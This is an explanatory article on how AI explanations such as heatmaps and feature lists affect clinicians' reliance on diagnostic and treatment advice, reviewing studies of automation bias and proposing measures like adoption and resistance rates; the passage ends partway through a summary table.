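# How AI explanations can mislead clinicians: automation bias and under-specified requirements

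## What is an AI explanation in medicine, and how is its effect measured?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis or a risk score. Much of the newer software uses machine learning. Developers fit a model to thousands of past cases, and the model then produces an answer for the next patient by a calculation too large for anyone to follow. Many systems therefore show an AI explanation, which is anything displayed beside the advice to account for it. Explainable AI, or XAI, is the collective name for the methods that produce these explanations. The hope is that clinicians will use the explanations to catch the software's mistakes, but experiments have so far had mixed results. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in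 medicine*, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, stayed the same in six and got worse in two.

In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old man comes to an emergency department short of breath, with swollen ankles and a temperature of 37.9 °C. He has heart failure, and the physician already suspects this when she opens his chest X-ray. The decision-support system displays only "Pneumonia, 84%". This is wrong, but nothing on the screen helps her discover the error, so she can only weigh the prediction against what she has seen for herself.

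Suppose the same line appears with a patch of red over the lower right lung. The physician now has something to check. If the red covers a shadow that fluid from a failing heart would explain just as well, she may notice this and reject the advice. Or she may see the shadow under the red and take it for the pneumonia.

### The forms an explanation takes

*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes explainability broadly as allowing users to understand how a technology arrives at its output, and adds that the concept has no settled definition. An explanation can be global, covering the model as a whole, or local, covering one prediction. Some models, such as a short decision tree, are simple enough for a user to read directly. For other models, developers usually run a separate method after the prediction to approximate what the model did.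 Researchers have separate tests for faithfulness, which is how closely the approximation matches the model's computation.

The red patch is a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output. Hildt describes a real example, in which Shad and colleagues trained three neural networks to sort brain scans by stage of dementia and used a method called LIME to mark the regions that contributed to each answer. LIME fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour on inputs close to a single case. A heatmap shows where the influential regions are, but not which of their features affected the output.

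When the advice is based on laboratory values and vital signs, the explanation may be a ranked list of the measurements that influenced it. For the man with heart failure, the list might put white cell count first, then temperature, then age, with a numerical weight for each. Such lists can be produced with LIME or with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs.

The system might instead display similar past cases, such as the five earlier X-rays that the model places closest to his, four of them from patients who turned out to have pneumonia. A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the output, for example, that the advice would change to heart failure if his temperature were 37.0 °C. A large language model (LLM), which produces text, can write a rationale that looks very much like a note from a colleague, such as a paragraph explaining how the shadow at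 the base of the right lung, together with the raised temperature, favours infection over fluid.

All of these are meant to help clinicians reject bad advice by showing them the bad reasoning behind it. They are also meant to help clinicians accept good advice, and a Danish trial that Hildt discusses illustrates this second aim. Researchers in Copenhagen built a model that monitored emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it detected a cardiac arrest. The model recognised more arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so sooner. Yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers working without them. The alerts came with no explanation, and Hildt thinks this may have played an essential part in the dispatchers' reluctance to act on them, though she notes that nobody has studied their reasons and that the model also raised many false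 alarms.

### Automation bias

Under-reliance is ignoring a machine's advice when it is right, and over-reliance is accepting it when it is wrong. Much of the worry about over-reliance concerns automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence oneself.

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation, where manufacturers and regulators had installed many computers in cockpits to reduce human error. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of highly computerised aircraft and described the bias as using automated cues as a shortcut in place of vigilant searching and thinking. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors that result from it. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it or despite contrary evidence. They make an omission error when they miss a problem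 because the machine did not flag it.

Skitka tested for both with 80 students on a simplified desktop flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail but the gauges never would. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and almost a quarter followed all six.

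The aided students in this experiment still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84 for the unaided students, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. They also underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82% when the true figure was 94%. People can therefore underestimate an aid on average and still follow it when they should not.

Professionals behaved in much the same way. Aviation Today (2000) described simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, yet in a questionnaire afterwards they wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Skitka suggests that the causes include a preference for the least mental effort and a tendency to work less hard when sharing a task with a second "team member", even an electronic one. Alberdi et al. (2009)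 object that the term "over-reliance" can mislead because it seems to name a cause, and so invites remedies, such as more training, that address only some of the mechanisms behind these errors. The objection is fair, so here "over-reliance" means only the behaviour of accepting wrong advice, whatever its cause.

Both errors occur in medical imaging. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries, once with AI marks and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

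AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of omission errors by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the cancers that the tool failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on those images. This was a small pilot study, and the aided reading always came second. Explanations can do little to prevent this kind of error, since a tool that marks nothing usually doesn't explain why.

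### Wrong advice with no reason attached

Explanations cannot be the only cause of automation bias, because physicians also follow wrong labels that come with no explanation. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited 241 physicians through an online survey platform for two experiments, and analysed the answers of 223 after excluding those who got a control question wrong. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. According to the instructions, an AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity to it. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because both groups responded identically, and a physician could have worked this out from the recoveries.

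In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled "high" and 56% of those labelled "low". With 30 patients in each group, about ten fewer "low" patients received the drug, so about five fewer would be expected to recover. Afterwards the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. They rated it 69.5 for the "high" patients and 51 for the "low" patients, so they were almost exactly right about the "low" group even though they had undertreated it.

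The drug in the second experiment had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians nevertheless gave it to 78% of "high" patients and 37% of "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

The labels must have caused the gap between the two groups of patients, since nothing else distinguished the groups, but it is less clear how much of the result is automation bias. Vinas and colleagues also point to confirmation bias, because physicians tried the drug mainly where they expected it to work and so collected lopsided evidence. Another explanation they give is causal illusion, the impression that a treatment works when many patients take it and many recover. No group did the task without an AI, so the physicians might have come to believe in the useless drug even without labels. They also knew nothing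 about a patient beyond the label, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any validation. In the first experiment, the physicians' opinion of the AI's reliability did not predict how often they treated, which fits what Skitka found in her students.

An earlier and better-known experiment is closer to clinical work. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. Each image came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category in 79.7% of cases when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

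These numbers are striking, but they compare right advice with wrong advice. We don't know how the same radiologists would have rated the same 12 images unaided, and some of those images may have been difficult. The advice also came with a heatmap that could be on or off, as shown in pictures of the interface in the publisher's press release, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats results from single studies and simulated readings as a signal that calls for further testing, which seems about right here.

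### Four cases and two rates

The simplest way to measure an AI's influence is to count how often clinicians agree with it. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, eight of the 18 studies that recorded clinicians' actions did this. But this count doesn't distinguish between accepting good advice and accepting bad advice. A better measure counts only agreement with wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee doctors in breast imaging, scored a response as automation bias when it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, although this includes mistakes the trainees would have made without the AI.

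To separate influence from coincidence, researchers need to know what the clinician thought beforehand. There are then four cases.

| | AI advice is right | AI advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician was right beforehand** | The advice confirms a correct judgement | The clinician should resist |
| **Clinician was wrong beforehand** | The clinician should adopt the advice | Nobody has the answer, and the advice may harden or shift the error |

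Two of the cells give clinicians a clear chance to rely well or badly, and each yields a rate:

- Adoption rate: of the clinicians who were wrong and then received right advice, the share who changed to the right answer.
- Resistance rate: of the clinicians who were right and then received wrong advice, the share who kept the right answer.

Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice (adoption) and rejecting incorrect advice (resistance) at high rates. Both rates are needed because a physician who accepts all advice has perfect adoption and no resistance, while one who ignores all advice has the reverse. An explanation that only makes advice more convincing will raise adoption and lower resistance. To improve reliance, it has to help clinicians tell correct advice from incorrect advice. Jackson and colleagues recommend a similar goal for future studies, which they call "appropriate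 trust". Only 13 of the 45 studies they reviewed split their results by whether the AI was right.

Measuring these rates requires the clinician to commit to an answer before the advice appears (a human-first order), but many real systems display their advice from the start (AI-first). An AI-first experiment has no prior answer to record, so researchers have to use a comparison group without AI to estimate what clinicians would have done on their own.

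### Why an experiment needs three arms

That comparison group matters for another reason. Suppose large groups of physicians judge cases like that of the man with heart failure, in which the AI is wrong. (All figures in this example are invented.) In the group without AI, 75% reach the right diagnosis. In the group that sees only the wrong advice, 60% do, a drop of 15 percentage points. A third group sees the advice with a heatmap.

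If 75% of this group are right, the explanation has restored the accuracy that wrong advice took away. If 60% are right, it has not, and the result is called a failed rescue. If 52% are right, the explanation has done added harm, meaning that clinicians do worse with the advice and explanation than with the same advice alone. When the advice is wrong, added harm always involves a failed rescue, but a rescue can fail without added harm. Writers on the subject often treat the two as the same.

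An experiment with only two arms cannot distinguish these outcomes. A researcher who has only the 75% and the 52% knows that the advice and heatmap together did harm, but not how much of it the heatmap caused. With only the 60% and the 52%, the researcher can see the harm the heatmap added but not the harm from the advice itself. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that had no unaided arm. Half of its 44 physicians received error-free recommendations from a language model and half received flawed ones, and diagnostic accuracy was an adjusted 14 percentage points lower in the group with flawed advice. Some of that gap could be the benefit of good advice, so the trial cannot show how far the flawed advice pushed physicians below their unaided accuracy.

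AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study by Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan that used all three conditions. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations unaided, then with AI advice, then with advice and heatmaps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. When the advice came first, readers followed these altered recommendations in 36.1% of cases without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. The heatmaps helped here, but some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the readers saw the heatmaps last.

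A study's size matters as well as its design. When a study finds that explanations did not help clinicians catch an AI's errors, it has found no difference, and small experiments often miss modest differences. The trial of hospital physicians by Jabbour and colleagues was larger, so it is a more useful test than most.

### When does an explanation help on average?

An explanation may help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong. Whether it helps overall then depends on how often the AI is right. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy. Let the gain be the number of percentage points by which the explanation raises clinicians' accuracy when the advice is right, and the loss the number by which it lowers their accuracy when the advice is wrong, both measured against the same advice alone. Then

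average effect = *p* × gain − (1 − *p*) × loss.

Setting this to zero and solving for *p* gives the accuracy at which the explanation neither helps nor hurts:

break-even accuracy = loss / (gain + loss).

In a hypothetical example, an explanation raises clinicians' accuracy by 4 percentage points when the AI's advice is right and lowers it by 12 when the advice is wrong, so the AI's break-even accuracy is 12 / (4 + 12), or 75%. Over 1,000 patients, an AI that is 90% accurate gives right advice 900 times and wrong advice 100 times. The explanation then produces 36 extra correct decisions and 12 extra errors, a net gain of 24 correct decisions. With an AI that is 70% accurate, it produces 28 extra correct decisions and 36 extra errors, so patients would be better off if clinicians saw the advice alone. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured a gain of 6.3 points and a loss of 4.9 in medical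 students, which puts the break-even accuracy at about 44%.

The formula is useful because experimenters tend to include far more wrong advice than a deployed system would give. In the test sets of both Dratsch and Pesapane, 30% of the advice was wrong. An average over such a set is of little use to a hospital. The hospital can instead carry over the gain and the loss separately and weight them by the accuracy it observes, provided that clinicians do not become warier or more trusting as the error rate changes. If an explanation helps even when the advice is wrong, as in Milan, the loss is negative and there is no break-even point.

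An explanation's gain and loss depend on the two reliance rates. Suppose that clinicians working alone are right in a share *h* of cases, whether or not the AI is right, and that they change their minds only when they are wrong and the AI is right, or the reverse. When the advice is right, only clinicians who start out wrong can gain, so the average gain per case is (1 − *h*) times the rise in the adoption rate. When the advice is wrong, only those who start out right can lose, so the average loss per case is *h* times the fall in the resistance rate. If the explanation changes both rates by the same amount, total gain and loss balance when the AI's accuracy equals *h*. An explanation that simply makes clinicians follow the AI more often therefore helps when the AI is more accurate than they are, so it could help a trainee and harm a specialist.

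The break-even accuracy depends considerably on the assumption that *h* is the same in both situations. In the Copenhagen trial, the model and the dispatchers tended to miss the same patients. When that happens, fewer clinicians start with a right answer that wrong advice could change, so the break-even accuracy falls. The formula also counts all errors equally, although a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall affect the patient very differently. *p* has to be the accuracy for the patients at hand. A model that is 90% accurate overall may be 70% accurate for some group of them, and in the invented example above, its explanations would then do net harm to that group while the hospital's average still looked good.

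## Do heatmaps and lists of reasons protect clinicians from wrong advice?

In a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether AI explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice. Regulators had begun to call for explanations as a safeguard against faulty models, but there was little evidence on whether they worked. The trial was a vignette study, meaning that clinicians made decisions about described patients rather than patients in their care. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part. Their median age was 34.

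The survey had nine vignettes of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. For each patient, clinicians reviewed the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure, and a patient could have more than one cause. Two vignettes came without AI, to measure unaided accuracy. In six others, clinicians also saw a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased to make systematic mistakes. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone (231 clinicians) or with heatmaps (226).

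Without help, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data) in brackets.

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

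The biased advice clearly did harm. Clinicians were right in about 73 of 100 judgements without AI and about 62 with the biased predictions alone. With heatmaps, they were right in about 64, a recovery of roughly 2 of the 11 lost points that was not statistically significant. The heatmaps therefore failed to protect clinicians from the biased advice, but they did not add to the harm.

The confidence interval for the heatmaps' effect when the advice was biased runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. A gain of 7.2 points would undo almost two thirds of the damage from that advice. Heatmaps are therefore very unlikely to protect clinicians fully, but they could still give useful partial protection or add a small amount of harm.

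The estimates also indicate roughly how much biased advice a hospital could tolerate. Without heatmaps, the biased model lowered accuracy by almost four times as much as the standard model raised it, so AI advice would do net harm if more than about one in five predictions were biased. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about one in three. These thresholds are rough because they treat uncertain estimates as exact. They suggest that a hospital already using such a model would have no reason to hide its heatmaps, but good reason not to rely on them to protect clinicians from biased advice.

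### Advice about treatment

Several antidepressants may suit the same patient, so a choice of drug can't always be marked right or wrong, as a chest X-ray reading usually can. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) therefore asked five experienced psychopharmacologists to score 24 antidepressants for each of five invented patients, with 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one. In August 2019, 220 clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists, chose drugs in 17 scenarios. Five scenarios came without advice. The other 12 included a recommendation, and one recommendation in three was for a drug the panel considered a poor choice, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease due to high blood pressure.

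There was no real model behind the recommendations. The researchers wrote them, and showed each one in one of four ways:

- with no explanation;
- with a "placebo" sentence, which said only that the recommendation rested on the patient's diagnostic codes;
- with a list of four features of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction;
- with prescribing rules of thumb from two experts, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient who cannot sleep.

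The prescribers averaged 0.357 unaided. When given wrong recommendations, they averaged 0.298 with no explanation, 0.311 with the placebo, 0.327 with the rules of thumb and 0.262 with the list of features. Only the score with the list of features was significantly below the unaided score.

The evidence that the list made wrong advice more harmful is weak. The significant difference is between prescribers with no help and prescribers with wrong advice plus a list. Testing whether the list added harm requires comparing 0.262 with 0.298, and their confidence intervals (0.214 to 0.310 and 0.250 to 0.345) overlap over much of their length. Each prescriber also saw only one wrong recommendation with each type of explanation. Here again, the explanation failed to protect prescribers from wrong advice. It may also have added harm, but a larger experiment would have to confirm that.

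Even with right advice and no explanation, prescribers scored only 0.394, while following every recommendation would have given an overall score of 0.667. Many of them evidently ignored the system. Jacobs and colleagues found that prescribers with no knowledge of machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. Wrong advice still lowered the average score, but it had little effect on prescribers' confidence, which averaged 3.62 on a five-point scale after wrong advice and 3.67 with no advice.

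Treatment decisions for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are even harder to score because experts disagree about the best dose. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) therefore measured how much advice changed the doses doctors prescribed, but not whether the changes were right. Their 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 patients. Depending on the patient, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI system's suggested dose, or the AI's dose with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

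The AI's suggestion moved the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour when it came alone and 85 ml an hour when it came with the list of reasons. The vasopressor dose moved by the same amount in both cases, so the list had no visible effect on how much doctors followed the AI. Nagendran and colleagues say the suggestion alone may already have moved the doctors as far as they were willing to go, or the list may have been too crude to persuade anyone. Some doctors commented that the measurements on it made no physiological sense to them. Doctors' ratings of the list's usefulness were also unrelated to how closely they followed the AI's advice, so questionnaires are a poor guide to an explanation's effect.

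Since the experiment had no correct doses, it cannot show whether the list of reasons protected doctors from wrong advice or made their decisions worse. If explanations did harm by making advice more persuasive in general, doctors who saw the list should have moved their doses further toward the advice than doctors who didn't. They did not, so this kind of harm looks less likely, at least with lists as simple as this one.

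*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports a later study by the same team on whether doctors look to explanations when advice seems wrong. Nineteen intensive care physicians wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter as the nurse. They examined the mannequin, read the charts and stated their doses. A screen then showed a safe or an unsafe recommendation with four kinds of explanation, including examples from the training data and a list of influential measurements, and the physicians could change their doses.

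The physicians looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, averaging 962 gaze fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received about 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, a difference too small to establish with 19 physicians. They seem to have noticed a problem with the unsafe advice without turning to the explanations to identify it. Their final vasopressor doses were also much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones (0.30 compared with 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute), although the unsafe recommendations may have been further from any sensible dose to begin with.

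This is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence against explanations than it may appear. The researchers made up the explanations for a fictional system and used the same four kinds with safe and unsafe advice, so the explanations may have contained no clue that the advice was wrong. Every physician saw the explanations, so we don't know how they would have done with the advice alone.

### The search for added harm

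The review by Jackson and colleagues found that explanations lowered performance in two of 13 studies. Those two studies are the obvious ones to check for added harm.

In *Diagnostic decisions of specialist optometrists exposed to ambiguous deep-learning outputs* (Carmichael, Costanza and colleagues, 2024), 30 optometrists at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London diagnosed 30 patients from cross-sectional scans of the retina. The AI was an older system that its developers had validated on scans from 2012 to 2017. One algorithm coloured in the abnormal features it found on the scan, such as pockets of fluid, and a second used the coloured map to assign probabilities to possible diagnoses. The optometrists diagnosed ten patients without AI, ten with the AI's diagnoses, and ten with both the diagnoses and the coloured overlay. The researchers deliberately picked many cases in which the AI was wrong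 or undecided.

The optometrists agreed with the reference diagnosis in 81% of cases without AI, 75% with the AI's diagnosis, and 68% with both the diagnosis and the overlay. The drop from 75% to 68% was statistically significant, and it is harm that the overlay added beyond the effect of the diagnosis alone. Splitting the cases by whether the AI was right helps explain this drop.

| | AI diagnosis alone | AI diagnosis with overlay |
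|---|---|---|
| AI right | 199 of 210 correct (95%) | 174 of 210 correct (83%) |
| AI wrong | 25 of 90 correct (28%) | 30 of 90 correct (33%) |

When the AI's advice was wrong, the optometrists did slightly better with the overlay, but the difference was not significant. All of the harm came from cases in which the AI was right and the optometrists disagreed with it after seeing the overlay. In one case, the AI correctly classified an eye as normal, but the overlay coloured a few small areas as a membrane on the retina, and seven optometrists diagnosed a membrane. In another, the AI correctly diagnosed the dry form of macular degeneration, but the overlay marked possible fluid, a sign of the wet form, and eleven optometrists diagnosed the wet form. These two cases account for 16 of the 25 correct answers lost compared with the matched cases without an overlay.

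The optometrists were, in a sense, using the explanation as its designers would want. They checked the AI's advice against the evidence shown and overruled it when the two did not match. But the evidence was less reliable than the advice. The optometrists also reported more trust in the AI when the overlay was present, even though they agreed less often with its correct diagnoses.

The estimated size of the effect may be unreliable. Each patient appeared in only one of the three formats, so the comparison depends on how well the researchers matched the three sets of ten patients, and one awkward scan could shift the result noticeably. Carmichael and colleagues also doubt some of their own reference diagnoses. When they left out the three cases of retinal membrane, the drop from 81% to 75% was no longer significant, so the harm from the advice alone is uncertain.

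The other study, by Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), concerns skin cancer. According to Jackson and colleagues, clinicians who lacked confidence in their first diagnosis were more likely to switch to the AI's, and Tschandl's team advised confident experts to ignore AI support or do without it. Jackson and colleagues do not report how much accuracy fell when the AI came with an explanation, or whether it fell when the advice was right or when it was wrong.

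Jackson and colleagues cite both studies to support the claim that explanations can do harm by making clinicians accept wrong advice more often. This is wrong for the optometrists, who did worse because they rejected correct advice. A hospital worried about over-reliance might tell its staff to be more sceptical of the AI, which would probably have made the results at Moorfields worse.

An older experiment from Google had a somewhat similar result. In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 retinal photographs from 1,612 patients for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. The ophthalmologists read the images unaided, with an AI model's grades, or with the grades and a heatmap. With heatmaps, they became more accurate on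 eyes with retinopathy but less accurate on eyes without it.

Taly, Joseph and colleagues (2019) report results for diseased eyes in an earlier version of the analysis with almost the same title. Readers chose the right grade out of five in 47.5% of these cases unaided, 56.9% with the model's grade, and 61.5% with both the grade and the heatmap. The model alone was right in 57.5%. The heatmaps helped when the image was poor or the model's prediction was uncertain, but made no difference for most images.

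The loss on healthy eyes can be consistent with a summary by the trade outlet Ophthalmology 360, which reports that specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom readers correctly clear) stayed high in all three conditions. If the specificity figure concerns moderate or worse retinopathy, as the summary's accuracy figures do, a reader who grades a healthy eye "mild" is wrong but doesn't lower specificity. Perhaps a patch of colour on a healthy retina led some readers to see slight damage there, much as the overlay did at Moorfields. This would count as added harm only if these readers also did worse than they had with the model's grade alone. The clinical consequence is probably modest, perhaps an earlier follow-up appointment, and the gain on diseased eyes may well outweigh it.

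### What the review's count includes

The review's other 11 studies also need careful interpretation. Jackson and colleagues count a chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024) among the five in which explanations improved performance. But everyone in that experiment saw an explanation. The researchers compared two types of explanation, with no group that worked unaided or received advice alone.

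The 220 participants, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight X-rays in 2022. They looked at each image first and then saw advice from a simulated assistant, which was right six times and wrong twice. Some participants also saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly informed the advice. The others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's X-ray. Radiologists on the research team had made both kinds of explanation by hand.

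When the advice was right, physicians with boxes were correct in 92.8% of cases and those with example images in 85.3%. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that was not significant in an experiment with few wrong cases. Boxes were therefore 7.5 points better than examples on right advice and 2.5 points worse on wrong advice, so by the break-even formula they would be the better choice for any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. The low accuracy on wrong advice hardly suggests that either type of explanation protects physicians strongly. But some of these X-rays may have been difficult, and without an unaided group we can't tell how many of the errors the advice caused.

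Prinster and colleagues also timed the decisions. Physicians with boxes agreed with the AI faster, whether its advice was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. It could explain the whole pattern, since people who agree more readily do better when the AI is right and worse when it is wrong. But a box is quick to check, so it is hard to tell from decision times alone whether a physician checked it before agreeing.

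Radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only when correct advice came with low confidence, while other physicians did so only when it came with high confidence. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues also emphasise how much clinicians differ in trust, reliance and performance when estimating fetal age with the help of example images. An average effect close to zero may therefore hide gains for some clinicians and losses for others.

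Jackson and colleagues also state that in three studies explanations made clinicians accept wrong advice more often than they would have without them. Two of these studies are the experiments by Prinster and by Jacobs. Prinster's experiment had no group without explanations, and in Jacobs's the relevant difference was not significant. The claim may be true, but these two experiments do not establish it.

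The count also leaves out some evidence, because the review excluded studies with fewer than 30 participants. That rules out the studies of ten ophthalmologists at Google and six radiologists in Milan. The review also combines experiments that test quite different things. An experiment in which all the advice is right can show that explanations improve accuracy, but not whether they protect clinicians from wrong advice. The counts of five, six and two fairly summarize how varied the results are, but they shouldn't be used to decide whether explanations protect clinicians.

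### Results in favour of explanations

A 2024 study by Jin, Fatehi and colleagues is evidence for AI advice but offers very little for heatmaps. In it, 35 neurosurgeons graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour. They were right in 82.5% of cases unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction brought 5.2 points of the 6-point gain and the heatmap 0.8. Jackson and colleagues reasonably put this study among the six with no effect. These figures are also averages over all cases, so they don't show how the surgeons did when the AI was wrong.

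A larger study of brain scans provides better evidence for explanations. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) analysed readings by 125 people from ten countries who looked for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The readers assessed the same 50 cases in three separate sessions: without AI, with the AI's prediction, and with the prediction and annotations on the scan. The annotations made readers less likely to reject correct advice and improved their accuracy and confidence, particularly on difficult cases with a bleed.

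The study has since appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*, and *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the published version. The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 novices, and the AI was wrong in 20% of cases. When the AI's advice was correct and annotated, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI. A reader who is right 80% of the time unaided would then be right about 88% of the time. Because the comparison is with unaided reading, the improvement combines the benefit of the advice with that of the annotations.

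Gaube and colleagues conclude that under-reliance on AI advice did more harm than over-reliance. This is a useful correction to a literature that focuses heavily on automation bias, and other work supports it. *Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports simulations with more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans and heart tracings. Participants gave their own judgement before seeing the AI's. The advice raised their average accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and ignoring good advice was more common and more harmful than following bad advice.

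This is partly because an AI that is right in 80% of cases gives clinicians four times as many chances to reject good advice as to accept bad advice. Even a moderate tendency to reject good advice can therefore cause more errors than a strong tendency to accept bad advice. An explanation that reduces under-reliance is valuable in this situation, but it may not help in the 20% of cases where the AI is wrong. Neither the abstract nor Yesil's summary gives an accuracy figure for those cases. The brain-scan study is good evidence that annotations help clinicians accept correct advice, but it doesn't show whether annotations protect them from wrong advice.

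The Milan experiment is the main exception. Its six radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when they had heatmaps, though practice may account for part of this. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues had 76 times as many participants and found a much smaller benefit, if any. Specialists in a narrow field may be able to use a heatmap in a way that general hospital clinicians cannot, but six people are too few to establish this.

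Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) were similarly hesitant after reviewing studies of imaging alone. Their review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, covers 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and related methods often improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, but their effect on decisions and on automation bias was less clear. The reviewers treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, whatever its design, and by that standard the Milan result would be weak evidence.

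Most of these experiments took place between 2018 and 2023, and their models are now outdated. This seriously limits what they can show about how often clinicians will meet wrong advice today or what current systems' explanations look like, particularly now that language models can write theirs in prose. It matters less for how clinicians react to a wrong answer shown with a heatmap or a list of reasons. In the experiments by Jacobs, by Prinster and with the eye-tracking glasses, the researchers made up the advice themselves, so a better model would not have changed what the clinicians saw.

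In the table below, "advice" means the AI's output without an explanation. The accuracy column is often empty because few of the experiments measured the effect of the explanation separately from the effect of the advice when the AI was wrong.

| Study | Design | Participants | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | Vignettes with chest X-rays; unaided, advice, advice with heatmap | 457 hospital clinicians | About 62% with biased advice, 64% with heatmap; 73% unaided | Failed rescue, no added harm |
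| Jacobs and colleagues | Antidepressant vignettes; unaided, advice, advice with one of three explanations | 220 prescribers | Score of 0.298 with advice, 0.262 with feature list; 0.357 unaided | Failed rescue; added harm possible but not shown |
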